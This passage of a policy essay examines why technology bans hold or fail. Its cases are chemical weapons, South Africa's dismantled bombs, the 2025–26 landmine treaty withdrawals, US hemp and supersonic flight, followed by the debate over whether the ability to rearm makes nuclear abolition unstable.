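The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It also requires members to destroy or convert their production plants. Fourteen countries declared 97 plants. Under inspection by the treaty's own body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses, such as making medicines or pesticides. A converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons production than any other chemical factory.

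Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States, the last, in July 2023. The work ran late because burning or neutralising nerve gas safely is slow and people living nearby objected.

Armies had partly lost interest in chemical weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention banned them. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, the wind can blow the gas back at the attacker, and other weapons do most of the same jobs more predictably. The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, long before the convention, and in 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock.

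But military interest in chemical weapons had not disappeared. The same Congress was funding a new generation of them, and American production resumed in 1987 after an 18-year halt. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents on a large scale in the 1980s, against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers who had little protection. So the convention banned weapons that some governments still wanted, and it probably did most to restrain those that expected to fight badly equipped enemies.

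The Chemical Weapons Convention did not restrain every state. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon doubted that it had declared its full stockpile. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later held the Syrian government responsible for another sarin attack, in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone used a Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it. North Korea has never joined the convention and is widely thought to have a large stockpile.

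These cases limit the claim about chemical weapons but don't overturn it. A laboratory can make the few grams of nerve agent needed for an assassination, but gassing a whole front line would take thousands of tonnes and a large plant, and the declared plants have been destroyed or converted. The converted factories and the wider chemical industry could still supply much of what such a plant needs. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

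### South Africa's atomic bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six bombs and parts of a seventh. They used the simplest design, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another.

Soon after taking office in 1989, President F. W. de Klerk decided to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. In 1990 and 1991 technicians took the bombs apart, melted the uranium cores and recast the metal for storage. Staff shredded the design documents, and the enrichment plant shut down. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993. International inspectors checked the plant's operating records against the uranium in store and found no sign that any was missing. They also watched workers fill the test shafts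 in the Kalahari desert.

South Africa kept the uranium. It has since used some to make medical isotopes, but estimates from around 2015 put the remainder at about 220 kilograms, which would be enough for four bombs at roughly 55 kilograms each. American governments have repeatedly asked South Africa to give up or dilute this stock, without success. South Africa is therefore hard to place on Cliff and colleagues' scale of irreversibility. It gave up its weapons enrichment plant, which counts as a far-reaching step, but kept the material that such a plant produces.

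Expertise remained as well. In 2004, at an engineering firm near Johannesburg, South African police found shipping containers full of equipment meant for a uranium enrichment plant in Libya. Some of the people involved had worked for or supplied South Africa's old nuclear programme, which had ended more than ten years earlier.

South Africa still had the uranium and some of its specialists were still working, so it could probably have rebuilt a crude bomb within a few years. No government since has shown any sign of wanting one. A white minority government had built the bombs because it feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola. By 1990 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was independent and the Cold War was ending. The African National Congress, which has led every government since 1994, opposed nuclear weapons and gained standing abroad because the country no longer had them.

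The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed little to South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons, since the country joined after dismantling them. But one motive for the decision was to rejoin the world's trade and diplomacy, and joining the treaty offered a way to do that. Since then, inspections have mostly reassured other countries that nothing has changed. South Africa has not had a government that felt seriously threatened, which would be a much harder test of the ban.

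### Four conditions

Four features recur in accounts of why these bans worked: users had a good substitute, owners destroyed the plants or weapons, outsiders could detect violations, and there were few producers. The table compares the four successes with three bans on technologies that came back.

| Case | Good substitute | Physical destruction | Detectable violations | Few producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
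| Leaded petrol in cars | Yes | Little; aviation still uses the additive | Yes, by testing fuel | Yes, of the additive |
| CFCs | Yes, until one became scarce | Old plants, but similar ones remain | Yes, after a delay | Yes in 1986 |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, for most armies | Yes, if declared | Large plants, but not laboratories | Fairly few |
| South Africa's bombs | No longer needed | Bombs and plant, but not uranium | Yes, for declared material | One |
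| *Came back:* American beer | No | Some breweries | Poorly | No |
| *Came back:* Japanese commercial whaling | Yes, other meat | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Came back:* ground-launched missiles | Yes, at sea and in the air | Yes, 2,692 missiles | Mostly | Two |

Bans on technologies with few producers have both succeeded and failed. Two countries made the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, and a decision by the United States alone was enough to end the treaty. A small group can agree on a ban more easily, but each member has more power to break it.

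Detection has a similar record. When a government is the violator, detection helps only if other countries are willing to act. Japan's whaling ships were easy to spot, and inspectors reported Iran's reinstalled centrifuges almost at once, but neither country stopped. China did act against CFC-11, but the violators were private companies breaking Chinese law, and the government gained nothing by protecting them.

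Destruction looks more promising, but it can easily achieve little, as it did with the ground-launched missiles, whose naval version stayed in production. Destroying a stock matters most when nobody is still making more. Destroying a plant matters most when no legal plant can do the same work, which was not the case for CFC-11.

Whether a ban lasts seems to depend most on how the substitute compares with going back to the banned technology. Naval missiles were a substitute that could be turned into the banned weapon by changing the launcher. HCFC-141b worked well until its price rose, and then foam makers could return to CFC-11 by adjusting a recipe. Unleaded petrol was introduced alongside cars that lead would damage, so each one sold made the switch harder to undo.

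Seven cases, picked because their outcomes were already known, cannot show how much each condition contributes. South Africa kept enough uranium for several bombs and people who knew how to use it, but it had no enemy, which suggests that the list of conditions is also incomplete.

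## What happened when bans were lifted

American beer and ground-launched missiles came back within 16 days, and Japanese commercial whaling came back overnight, because someone was already doing nearly the same thing legally. Landmines, hemp and supersonic airliners had less legal activity to build on. Governments have lifted bans on landmines and hemp and are trying to lift those on supersonic airliners. The results so far range from a hemp boom that collapsed to an airliner that doesn't exist yet.

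### The landmine treaty

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring these mines. It does not cover anti-tank mines, which vehicles set off. A new member has four years to destroy its stock and ten years to clear any mined land.

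Most treaty members destroyed their mines. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from an annual survey by campaigners, counts 94 countries that have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 and still hold stocks. The treaty also lets members keep some mines for training and research, and 62 do. Bangladesh and Finland each keep more than 12,000, and another 21 countries each keep more than 1,000. An army can use these to test detectors and teach soldiers to clear minefields, but it could not defend a border with them. Finland's reserve is about 1% of the number it now wants to buy.

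A country can leave the mine ban treaty by giving six months' notice. It has to explain its reasons, but nobody rules on whether they are good enough. If the country is at war when the six months run out, it stays bound until the war ends. This rule is meant to hold countries to the ban when mines are most tempting, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

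Five countries near Russia gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty banning landmines, the first withdrawals in its history. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced their plans in March, and Finland followed in April. All five submitted their notices between 27 June and 20 August. At the treaty's annual meeting that December, the members recorded their "regret". According to Abramson, New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Most members have stayed. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearing charity MAG, counts 162 countries committed to the ban, including Lebanon, which joined recently.

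### Plans and deliveries

The table separates what governments have said they will do about landmines from what factories have made. Headlines about the return of landmines to Europe tend to conflate the two.

| Country | Left the treaty | Plans for anti-personnel mines | Orders and deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 December 2025 | Production is a future option | None reported |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 | No production plan, but officials say it could start quickly | None reported |
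| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | Domestic production, at first expected in 2026 | Anti-tank mines only |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | One million mines, with production from 2028 | No contract as of October 2026 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | Millions of mines for its eastern border | Talks with manufacturers |

*Lithuanian military receives Estonian anti-tank mines worth over €3m* (2026), by the national broadcaster LRT, reports a shipment that arrived in June 2026. Lithuania could have bought those mines without leaving the treaty, so the delivery doesn't by itself show an effect of the withdrawal.

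Finland has published the most detailed plan. In Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), a Finnish news report from October, Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, says the Defence Forces want to buy one million mines from Finnish manufacturers. They have set aside about €100 million, or roughly €100 a mine. The two kinds they want are a pressure mine that lies on or under the ground and a tube that soldiers fix to a tree and connect to a tripwire. Finland had both kinds until it gave them up in 2012.

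The mines are simple enough that, by Mikkonen's count, about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them. Some are arms manufacturers that already produce explosive charges and grenades, and others are machining firms. Several suppliers could also share the work by making different components. But in October the army was still finding out which companies were interested. It had signed no contract for Finnish-made mines and planned no subsidies to help a company set up production.

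If production starts in 2028, Finland's restart time will be at least two years, which is long for a weapon whose old version dated from the 1960s. The schedule has already slipped, since Erling (2025), in *Exclusive-Poland to start producing anti-personnel mines to lay along eastern border*, reported that Finland and Lithuania had both expected to begin in 2026. Finland's limited preparation may partly explain the delay. Mikkonen says that work on the purchase began once the withdrawal took effect in January, after the six-month notice period.

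Finland also has little choice but to make new mines itself, because it destroyed about a million after it joined the treaty. Most of its usual arms suppliers are in countries that still belong to the treaty, so they cannot sell it any. The United States, South Korea and Israel are among the few partners outside the treaty. The United States kept its stock, so it does not have to wait for new mines to be made.

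Poland started with more industry. It had stopped making anti-personnel mines in the mid-1980s and later scrapped its stock, but the state-owned company Belma kept making other mines for the army. In December 2025 Belma was producing about 100,000 mines of all types a year. Its chief executive, Jarosław Zakrzewski, told Erling that it could make up to 1.2 million in 2026 and that he expected Polish demand of five to six million. Even at 1.2 million a year, meeting that demand would take more than four years. The defence ministry had not yet placed an order.

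After Poland left the treaty, its armaments agency prepared to consult manufacturers about buying more than ten million anti-personnel mines, according to Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*, an interview with Zakrzewski. He said Belma had increased its capacity for anti-tank products 35-fold and, unlike most of its rivals, did not depend on foreign components. He was bidding for the work, so his claim about rivals should be treated with caution. The anti-tank investment matters more, because Belma could make it while Poland was still bound by the treaty, and much of it should also be useful for producing anti-personnel mines.

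One of those rivals, Niewiadów, decided to restart large-scale production after parliament passed the withdrawal law in June 2025, according to Defence24's *Polish Industry Resumes Production of Anti Personnel Mines*. That headline was premature, since on 1 December 2026 the company was still opening talks with Forcit, a Finnish explosives manufacturer, on a joint venture to make Forcit's mines in Poland. Teige (2026) reports in *Forcit Eyes Mine Production in Poland* that the investment depends on financing and a first order from a Polish customer, and that the partners have not settled ownership, licensing or a site.

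Almost a year after the first withdrawals took effect, the public record contains announcements, consultations and negotiations, but no delivery of new anti-personnel mines to any of the five armies. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026), published in late November, still describes Polish and Finnish production as a plan. Secret deliveries are possible, since the Polish ministry does not disclose its orders.

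### Why Finland accepted the ban and then left it

Finland has a very long border with Russia and an army of conscripts and reservists, and it joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012. Anna Savolainen's *From expendable to indispensable?* (2026), a study for the Swedish defence research agency FOI, examines why a country in that position gave up its mines and then wanted them back. It cites political shifts in the United States and Finland, as well as Finland's population and economy. Above all, it finds that the war in Ukraine changed Finnish assessments of Russian strategy and tactics.

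Mikkonen's account agrees with this. He says Finnish officers discussed types of mines and their effects with Ukrainians, and that what they learned was one reason Finland chose to leave the treaty. Finland had accepted the ban when its leaders believed the army could do without mines. Their judgement of the alternatives changed, although the mines were much the same.

In Ritchie's terms, the treaty had removed the materials and weakened the institutions of landmine warfare in Finland, but the motive for using mines returned within a few years. The competencies may have survived, since soldiers who clear mines have to know how armies lay them.

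Finland has left the treaty but is still affected by the obligations of allies that remain in it. FOI expects particular trouble with Sweden, which has close defence ties with Finland and interprets its own obligations strictly. Swedish soldiers may have to avoid helping with Finnish minefields even when the two armies fight side by side. NATO will need working rules for this quickly, and mines become more awkward to use the more NATO members remain in the treaty.

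### The dispute over bringing mines back

Campaigners mainly cite the harm to victims. MAG reports that mines and other unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before. About 84% of them were civilians, and half were children. Mines also keep killing people after a war ends. In a Landmine Monitor (2025) press release, Mark Hiznay, the survey's editor for ban policy, warns that clearing the land can take decades and enormous resources. According to the survey, 26 of the 32 member countries that still have mined land to clear have been clearing it for 20 years or more.

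Głębocka, a researcher for Amnesty International, adds in *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe* that a minefield on Poland's border with Belarus could kill migrants who have nothing to do with a war. Amnesty has documented Belarusian officials forcing migrants across that border and Polish guards pushing them back. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urges the remaining members to condemn the withdrawals loudly, presumably to make further ones less likely.

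The governments argue that the ban restricts only one side, because Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Paweł Bejda, a Polish deputy defence minister, said in a March 2025 interview that his country had "no choice", according to the Kyiv Post. The war also explains the scale of Poland's plans. Polskie Radio's *Poland to resume anti-personnel mine production, plans border minefields* (2026) cites an estimate that Russian forces used about 1,500 mines per square kilometre of front in 2023. At that density, a strip one kilometre deep along Poland's 800-kilometre eastern border would need 1.2 million mines.

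Officials also say they will keep the danger to civilians small. Andrzej Szewiński, deputy chairman of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that in peacetime the minefields would "remain only on paper". Mikkonen says Finland will train with harmless devices, lay live mines only in a war or crisis, and know where they are afterwards.

The casualty figures do not show whether that is realistic, because they cover the whole world and include unexploded shells and armed groups' home-made mines. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines accounted for 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties that Landmine Monitor recorded. An army that maps its minefields should do less harm than a militia that doesn't, but maps get lost in wars, and a retreating army cannot go back to clear its mines. In Finland, for example, most mine accidents happened after the Second World War in Lapland, where retreating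 German troops had laid many mines.

The military argument is also hard to test. A minefield that deters an invasion leaves no evidence that it did so, and nobody knows how much a Polish or Finnish minefield would add to artillery, drones and anti-tank mines. Ukraine's experience has evidently persuaded the soldiers who studied it, but whether it persuades anyone else depends on how likely they think a Russian attack is.

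### Hemp in the United States

With landmines, the missing step is a government order. With American hemp, thousands of private producers were free to start at once. Hemp is a form of cannabis with very little THC, the substance that makes marijuana intoxicating. Farmers grew it for centuries to make rope and canvas, but it was already a minor crop when Congress passed the Marihuana Tax Act in 1937. The act left hemp legal to grow but required growers and mills to register, pay a tax and deal with narcotics officials, which discouraged most of those who were left.

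The US government needed hemp after Japan's conquest of the Philippines in 1942 cut off the supply of abaca, a fibre that the navy used for rope. The Department of Agriculture made a film called *Hemp for Victory*, supplied seed and promised to buy the crop, and a government company built 42 mills in the Midwest to process it. American farmers, who had been growing a few thousand acres at most, harvested about 146,000 in 1943.

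The tax act was in force the whole time, although officials applied it more leniently during the war. When the war ended and imports resumed, the government stopped buying and closed the mills. By 1948 the harvest had fallen 98%, to about 2,800 acres, and the last commercial growers quit in the late 1950s. The availability of buyers and mills explains these swings much better than the statute does.

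The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 treated hemp as an illegal drug unless the grower had a federal permit, which was very hard to get. A 2014 law allowed pilot projects, and in December 2018 Congress legalised hemp containing no more than 0.3% THC.

The first full season looked like a triumphant return. Farmers took out licences for more than 500,000 acres in 2019, although they planted far less, somewhere between 146,000 and 230,000 acres by different estimates. Within three years most of that had gone. The Department of Agriculture's surveys of hemp grown outdoors give these figures:

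| Year | Acres planted | Acres harvested |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 54,200 | 33,500 |
| 2022 | 28,300 | 18,300 |
| 2023 | 27,700 | 21,100 |
| 2024 | 45,300 | 32,700 |

Most farmers who grew hemp in 2019 grew it for cannabidiol, or CBD, a flower extract that shops were selling as a remedy for anxiety, pain and many other ailments. The flowers need drying soon after harvest, before a processor extracts the CBD, and there were too few dryers and processors for so large a crop. Many farmers also had no contract with a buyer, and some left their crop to rot. GenCanna, one of the biggest processors in Kentucky, filed for bankruptcy early in 2020.

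A shortage of processing plants cannot be the whole explanation. If processing had been the only bottleneck, raw hemp flowers would have been cheap and finished CBD expensive. But the price of CBD collapsed too, so there was more of it than people wanted. The Food and Drug Administration had added to the problem by maintaining that companies could not legally put CBD in food or sell it as a dietary supplement, which kept large food manufacturers away.

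The shortage of processing plants matters more for fibre, the crop's original use. A mill has to separate the long outer fibres from the woody core of the stalk, and it must be near the fields because the stalks are bulky. Farmers won't plant fibre hemp without a mill close by, and investors won't build a mill without farmers to supply it. In 1943 the government solved both problems by building the mills and contracting for the crop. After 2018 nobody did this on a comparable scale. Fibre acreage has grown since 2022, but in 2024 fibre hemp earned growers only about $11 million, compared with about $415 million for hemp flowers grown outdoors.

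Much of the hemp flower crop now goes into intoxicating products that Congress had not meant to legalise. In November 2025 Congress narrowed the definition of hemp to exclude most of these products, effective a year later. Investors who had doubted that hemp's legal status would last were partly right.

Farmers began growing hemp almost as soon as the law allowed, because they needed only seed and a field. A stable industry took much longer to develop.

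### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government tested the public's tolerance of these booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for about six months. Residents filed thousands of complaints, and roughly a quarter of those surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over American land without special permission.

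The ban did not cover flights over the ocean. Concorde, the British and French airliner, flew supersonically across the Atlantic from 1976 until 2003, slowing down before it reached the coast. It burned a lot of fuel to carry about 100 people, and only two airlines ever bought it. Congress had stopped funding an American rival in 1971, two years before the ban. The ban shrank the market, but it does not fully explain the absence of supersonic airliners, which failed commercially even on a route where they were legal.

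On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with limits on noise. The ban stays in force until the FAA issues a rule removing it, and the 180 days ran out in December 2025 without one. Under the order, the FAA has until June 2027 to complete a permanent noise standard.

The case for lifting the ban rests on new evidence about noise. In January 2025 a small test aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier over the Californian desert, and the company reported that no sonic boom reached the ground. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air at high altitude than in the warmer air near the surface. If an aircraft flies high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the warmer air below bends the shock wave back upwards before it reaches the ground. This works up to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the speed of sound,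 depending on the weather. An aircraft cruising at 1.15 times the speed of sound would spend about a quarter less time cruising than an ordinary airliner at 0.85. That saving is useful, but much smaller than Concorde's.

No supersonic airliner is ready to take advantage of the change. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, has yet to fly. Several airlines have placed orders or options, and Boom has aimed to carry passengers around the end of the decade, but it must first finish the aircraft, develop its engine and win safety approval for both. Rolls-Royce worked with Boom on an engine until it withdrew in 2022. Boom then set out to develop its own with smaller partners, an unusual burden for a new aircraft maker.

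Money may be the harder problem. A new airliner costs billions of dollars before the first sale. Aerion, another American company, was developing a supersonic business jet that was also supposed to cruise over land without a boom. It reported about $11 billion in orders but closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money to build the jet. In December 2025 Boom announced that it would sell a version of its engine as a power turbine for data centres, and raised $300 million. If that business succeeds, sales of the turbine, which was never banned, will help pay for the airliner.

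### What set the restart times

As with near beer, a surviving related industry helps most when its product is very similar to the banned one. Belma's anti-tank mines are similar to anti-personnel mines, so its workers have little new to learn. The aerospace industry's existing products are much less similar to Overture. Engineers never stopped designing supersonic fighters, but fighter engines do not have to run cheaply for thousands of hours between overhauls, as an airliner's must, and the large engine makers have other customers.

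How simple a technology is determines the minimum time a restart takes. Landmine Monitor lists armed groups in Colombia, Gaza, Myanmar and elsewhere that have recently made their own mines, and cites signs on social media that Ukrainian companies and individuals are making them too. A Finnish machining firm could presumably have a working prototype within weeks. Finland expects to wait until 2028 because it wants a million reliable mines from an approved supplier, and no supplier will buy the machinery before there is a contract. For Overture the minimum is many years, so the president would have had to issue an order earlier for it to make much difference now.

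How far the actual time exceeds that minimum depends on demand and finance. An army can provide both with one contract. Hemp growers had to find their own buyers, and the fibre business stalled because mills and farmers were each waiting for the other. It also depends on how much of the work people can do at the same time. Suppose a new landmine takes a year of contract negotiations, six months of tooling and six months of tests, or two years if these are done one after another. A government that negotiated during its notice period and paid for the tools before the contract was final could cut the wait after the ban to about a year.

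Peacetime delays are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a frightened government could act. The United States built most of a hemp industry, including the mills, within about two years of entering the Second World War, even though hemp takes a whole season to grow. Finland is planning for 2028 on the assumption that it has time to look for the right supplier. If war seemed close, Finland could pay several companies to start at once and accept a cruder mine.

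## Whether the ability to rebuild makes a weapons ban unstable

If Finland rushed its new landmines into production, its neighbours would have little reason to attack before the mines were ready, because mines can't be used to conquer a country. A country rushing to rebuild nuclear weapons would alarm its rivals much more. For the most powerful weapons, a short restart time might contribute to ending the ban, while for most technologies it matters only once the ban has ended.

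Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, feared that the ability to rebuild weapons would make a ban unstable. Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned for disarmament, thought this ability could help keep a ban in place, because nobody would gain by breaking the ban.

### Schelling's nervous world

Nuclear abolition became a respectable cause in Washington in 2007, when Henry Kissinger and three other elder statesmen endorsed it in a newspaper article. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that hardly anyone had asked why such a world would be safer. His own argument has three premises and a conclusion:

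1. The means to build nuclear weapons survive abolition. Countries still have the experts and laboratories, and enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer of a refrigerator.
2. Governments will plan to rebuild. A "responsible" government would make sure it had material available for a war, and would have to assume that its rivals had done the same.
3. The first country to get a few weapons gains a decisive advantage. It could bomb its enemy's nuclear facilities while it built more weapons, or threaten an attack unless the enemy let in teams to dismantle them.
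4. In a crisis, each government therefore gains by rebuilding first, or by striking its rival's facilities before the rival can rebuild.

Neither side has to want a war for this to happen. A peaceful government may start rebuilding only because it fears that its rival is about to, and the rival may then take this as proof of hostile plans. Schelling imagined a "nervous world" in which "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". A dozen or so countries would keep rebuilding plans on high alert, hold regular drills, and list each other's facilities as targets.

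Schelling pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and that the United States invented and used them before the war was over. In a war after a ban, countries would already know how to build them. He had argued since the 1970s that whether a country "has" the bomb depends on how many weapons it could produce, and how soon. The first two American bombs took about five years, but he thought India might need only a few weeks.

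In 2009, Schelling preferred a world with some nuclear weapons partly because relations among the main nuclear powers were quiet and he saw no sign of an arms race. That part of his case is weaker now that the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals has expired. But this does not show that a disarmed world would be stable, so it does not answer the rest of his argument.

### Weaponless deterrence

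Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the opposing idea, that the ability to rebuild can make a ban more stable, to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, an American plan to put dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. Because the authority could not defend a plant against the country it stood in, the report proposed spreading the plants among several countries. If one government seized its plants, the others could then seize theirs and be at no disadvantage.

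Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, any country that broke the ban would soon face rivals who had rearmed too. In his words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." He called this weaponless deterrence. His proposed treaty would let countries keep a defined level of readiness to rebuild, as well as defences against the small force that a cheat might assemble. According to a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, the treaty would need no world police because each nation would know that a breakdown was "to no one's advantage".

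People disagreed from the start about how soon the other countries could rearm. A reader wrote in The New York Review of Books in October 1984 that Schell hoped countries could do it in about a month. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman, who had reviewed Schell's book, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of everything. He was probably right that a month was too short, but a slower response need not be fatal if the cheating country takes just as long to rearm.

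Schelling also saw that former nuclear powers might deter each other by promising to rearm promptly if another did. He and Schell disagreed more about what a cheating country could do before its rivals caught up than about whether those rivals would respond.

### A race between two countries

Suppose that Eastmark and Westmark have both given up nuclear weapons and could each build a first bomb in six months. Eastmark secretly starts work. If Westmark finds out after one month and starts at once, it finishes one month after Eastmark, so cheating gains Eastmark a month at most. If Westmark finds out after five months, the gain is five months. In general,

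*Eastmark's lead* = *detection delay* + *Westmark's restart time* − *Eastmark's restart time*

Westmark also has some warning time before Eastmark builds its first bomb, equal to Eastmark's restart time minus the detection delay. It can use that time to negotiate, organise sanctions or attack the plant with ordinary weapons.

| Eastmark's restart time | Westmark's restart time | Detection delay | Warning | Eastmark's lead |
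|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 1 month | 23 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1 month | 5 months | None; Westmark finishes 2 months earlier |
| 1 month, using hidden plutonium | 24 months | 1 month | None | 24 months |

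If both countries take four times as long to restart, the lead is still one month, but Westmark gets much more warning. A difference between their restart times changes the lead directly. The worst case is a country that has scrapped everything and faces a rival with a hidden stock. Thorough disarmament therefore protects well against a cheat who has to start from nothing, but it leaves honest countries badly exposed to one who kept some plutonium.

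The lead also grows if Westmark hesitates. Ford cites the weapons inspector David Kay, who warned that governments sometimes overlook violations because they dislike the choices that would follow, as the Allies did with German rearmament between the wars. If Westmark spends three months arguing about whether the evidence is good enough, a one-month lead becomes a four-month lead.

Reacting quickly is also dangerous. If Westmark starts building on a false alarm, Eastmark will detect a real programme and respond, and the two will be racing although neither had cheated. Ford notes that a country would have to practise rebuilding to stay good at it, and in a tense period its rivals could easily mistake a drill for actual rebuilding.

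Recent work on AI agreements uses similar reasoning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates the time a country that has fallen behind has to respond as its catch-up time minus the delay in putting a response into effect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if monitoring is almost instantaneous, breaking an agreement first gives a decisive advantage only to a party that can finish the decisive act within hours. But good monitoring may not be enough if the winner takes everything. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), monitoring calms the early part of a race, but a competitor who sees that a rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with a way to share the prize.

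### Ford's doubts

Even with a one-month lead, Eastmark could use its first bomb to destroy Westmark's only weapons plant. If rebuilding the plant took another year, the lead would grow to 13 months. Weaponless deterrence therefore depends on whether the capacity to rebuild weapons can survive an attack.

Ford, a former American nuclear non-proliferation official, examined this problem in detail. He uses the term "countervailing reconstitution" for deliberately keeping the ability to build nuclear weapons in order to respond if another country rearms. In 2007 he presented the idea for the Bush administration as something that might help make abolition possible, so he did not start out as an opponent of it.

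Ford found that the ability to rebuild weapons would be harder to protect from attack than existing weapons are. An enemy has to find a patrolling submarine to stop its missiles, but it can stop an unassembled missile by hitting the warhead factory, the plutonium store, the port or the transport between them. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested burying the facilities deep underground and spreading them out. Ford replied that the facilities would have to keep working together after an attack, and that intact but isolated bunkers might not.

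Secrecy would protect the facilities, but it would also make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors who know where every plant is can report cheating quickly, which shortens a cheat's lead, but an attacker could use the same information to choose targets. The defence analyst Michael Mazarr, who broadly favours the idea, admitted that he was not sure anyone could resolve this conflict.

Countries would also start with unequal abilities to rearm. Russia rebuilds its warheads continually, while the United States stores and maintains them, so Russia can probably make many more plutonium cores a year. Skills would fade faster in some countries than in others, and Mazarr worried that a dictatorship might decide to rearm sooner than a democracy. A treaty could try to equalise the time each country needs to rearm, but Ford found it hard to imagine how. Governments would have to agree on secret warhead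 designs and military procedures, and later inventions could upset the balance. Countries might even compete to rearm faster than each other if the ban ended.

The threat to rearm deters only a country that wants to keep others from rearming. A government might want the bomb because it fears a neighbour's much larger army, or for prestige. It might be willing to accept a return to nuclear rivalry, in which case the threat would not deter it.

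Ford saw some merit in the idea. The United States already keeps fewer reserve warheads because it expects to be able to make new ones, and he thought this was a sensible use of spare capacity. Dozens of countries can also build nuclear weapons whether or not anyone plans for it. But he saw a "Catch-22" in using the idea as a basis for abolition. Governments would find the scheme too dangerous to accept while they still distrusted each other, and might no longer need it once they trusted each other enough to accept it.

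Foreign Policy In Focus, commenting on Ford's paper, points out that if countries forget how to build sophisticated weapons, they become less able to deter cheats, but the argument that this knowledge makes disarmament pointless also becomes weaker.

### Could a cheat hide?

Few people dispute that the basic knowledge would survive a ban, so Schelling's critics have mostly challenged his other assumptions, beginning with the one about stored plutonium.

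Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part I*, distinguishes three ways to cheat. A country could divert material from declared civilian plants, but inspectors would notice immediately. It could make new material in secret, though he says other countries have discovered every such programme so far. Or it could hide some of its old stock, which only the nine countries with unmonitored bomb material could do. He thinks inspectors would catch most of the nine, because their stocks are small enough to check against physical evidence. The exceptions are the United States and Russia, which made so much material during the Cold War that the margin of error in measuring it is enough for several hundred bombs. Either could probably hide enough for several dozen.

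That is a large exception, since these are the two countries whose rivalry would matter most. Bollfrass proposes that both countries exchange records and let inspectors check them decades before abolition, while they still have thousands of warheads and little reason to lie. He is also too confident about secret production, because a programme that nobody discovered would not be on his list. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years until a defector described it, although germs are easier to conceal than uranium plants.

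*Icon off the mark* (Müller 2017) gives a better reason to doubt that a government could keep a stock of plutonium hidden. The government would need guards and fences to protect the plutonium from thieves or rebel officers, and a team of experts who practised turning it into weapons. Inspectors with wide powers could look for all of these. A small stock might still escape notice on a military base, which already has guards and fences, but a whole team preparing to rebuild would be much harder to hide.

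Detection also has to lead to action, and it did not stop Iran from reinstalling its stored centrifuges. Bollfrass acknowledges that the United States knew about the South African, Israeli and Pakistani programmes, and all three got the bomb. He expects a disarmed world to have stronger arrangements for a swift response with conventional forces. Such a response is plausible against a small country, but the other powers would be very reluctant to attack Russia or China.

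### Are a few bombs decisive?

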